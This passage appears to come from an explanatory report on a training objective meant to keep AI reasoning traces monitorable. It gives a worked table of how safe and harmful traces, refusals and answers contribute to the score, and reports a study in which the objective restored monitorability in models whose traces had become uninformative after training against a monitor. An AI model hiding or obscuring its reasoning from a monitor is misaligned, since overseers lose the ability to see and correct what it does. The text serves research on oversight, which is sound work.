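This logarithm is positive if the trace makes the answer more likely than it would be without knowing the trace, and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Take the earlier example of a model that writes safe and harmful traces equally often, and refuses after 99% of the safe ones and 40% of the harmful ones. The four kinds of response then contribute:

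| Response | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A: safe trace, refusal | +0.35 |
| B: harmful trace, refusal | −0.55 |
| C: harmful trace, harmful answer | +0.68 |
| D: safe trace, harmful answer | −3.42 |

Both mismatches lower the total, and no judge has to decide what is safe. But the harmful response C raises the total most, so a developer would still need a reliable answer reward to suppress harmful answers.

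Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tested the objective on three models whose traces had become less informative, for example because of training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the objective made unsafe responses easier to predict and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

With a faulty answer reward, this objective would have the opposite effect to a reward for good-looking reasoning. If the answer was too long, a plan to keep to the word limit would score badly and an open plan to exceed it would score well.
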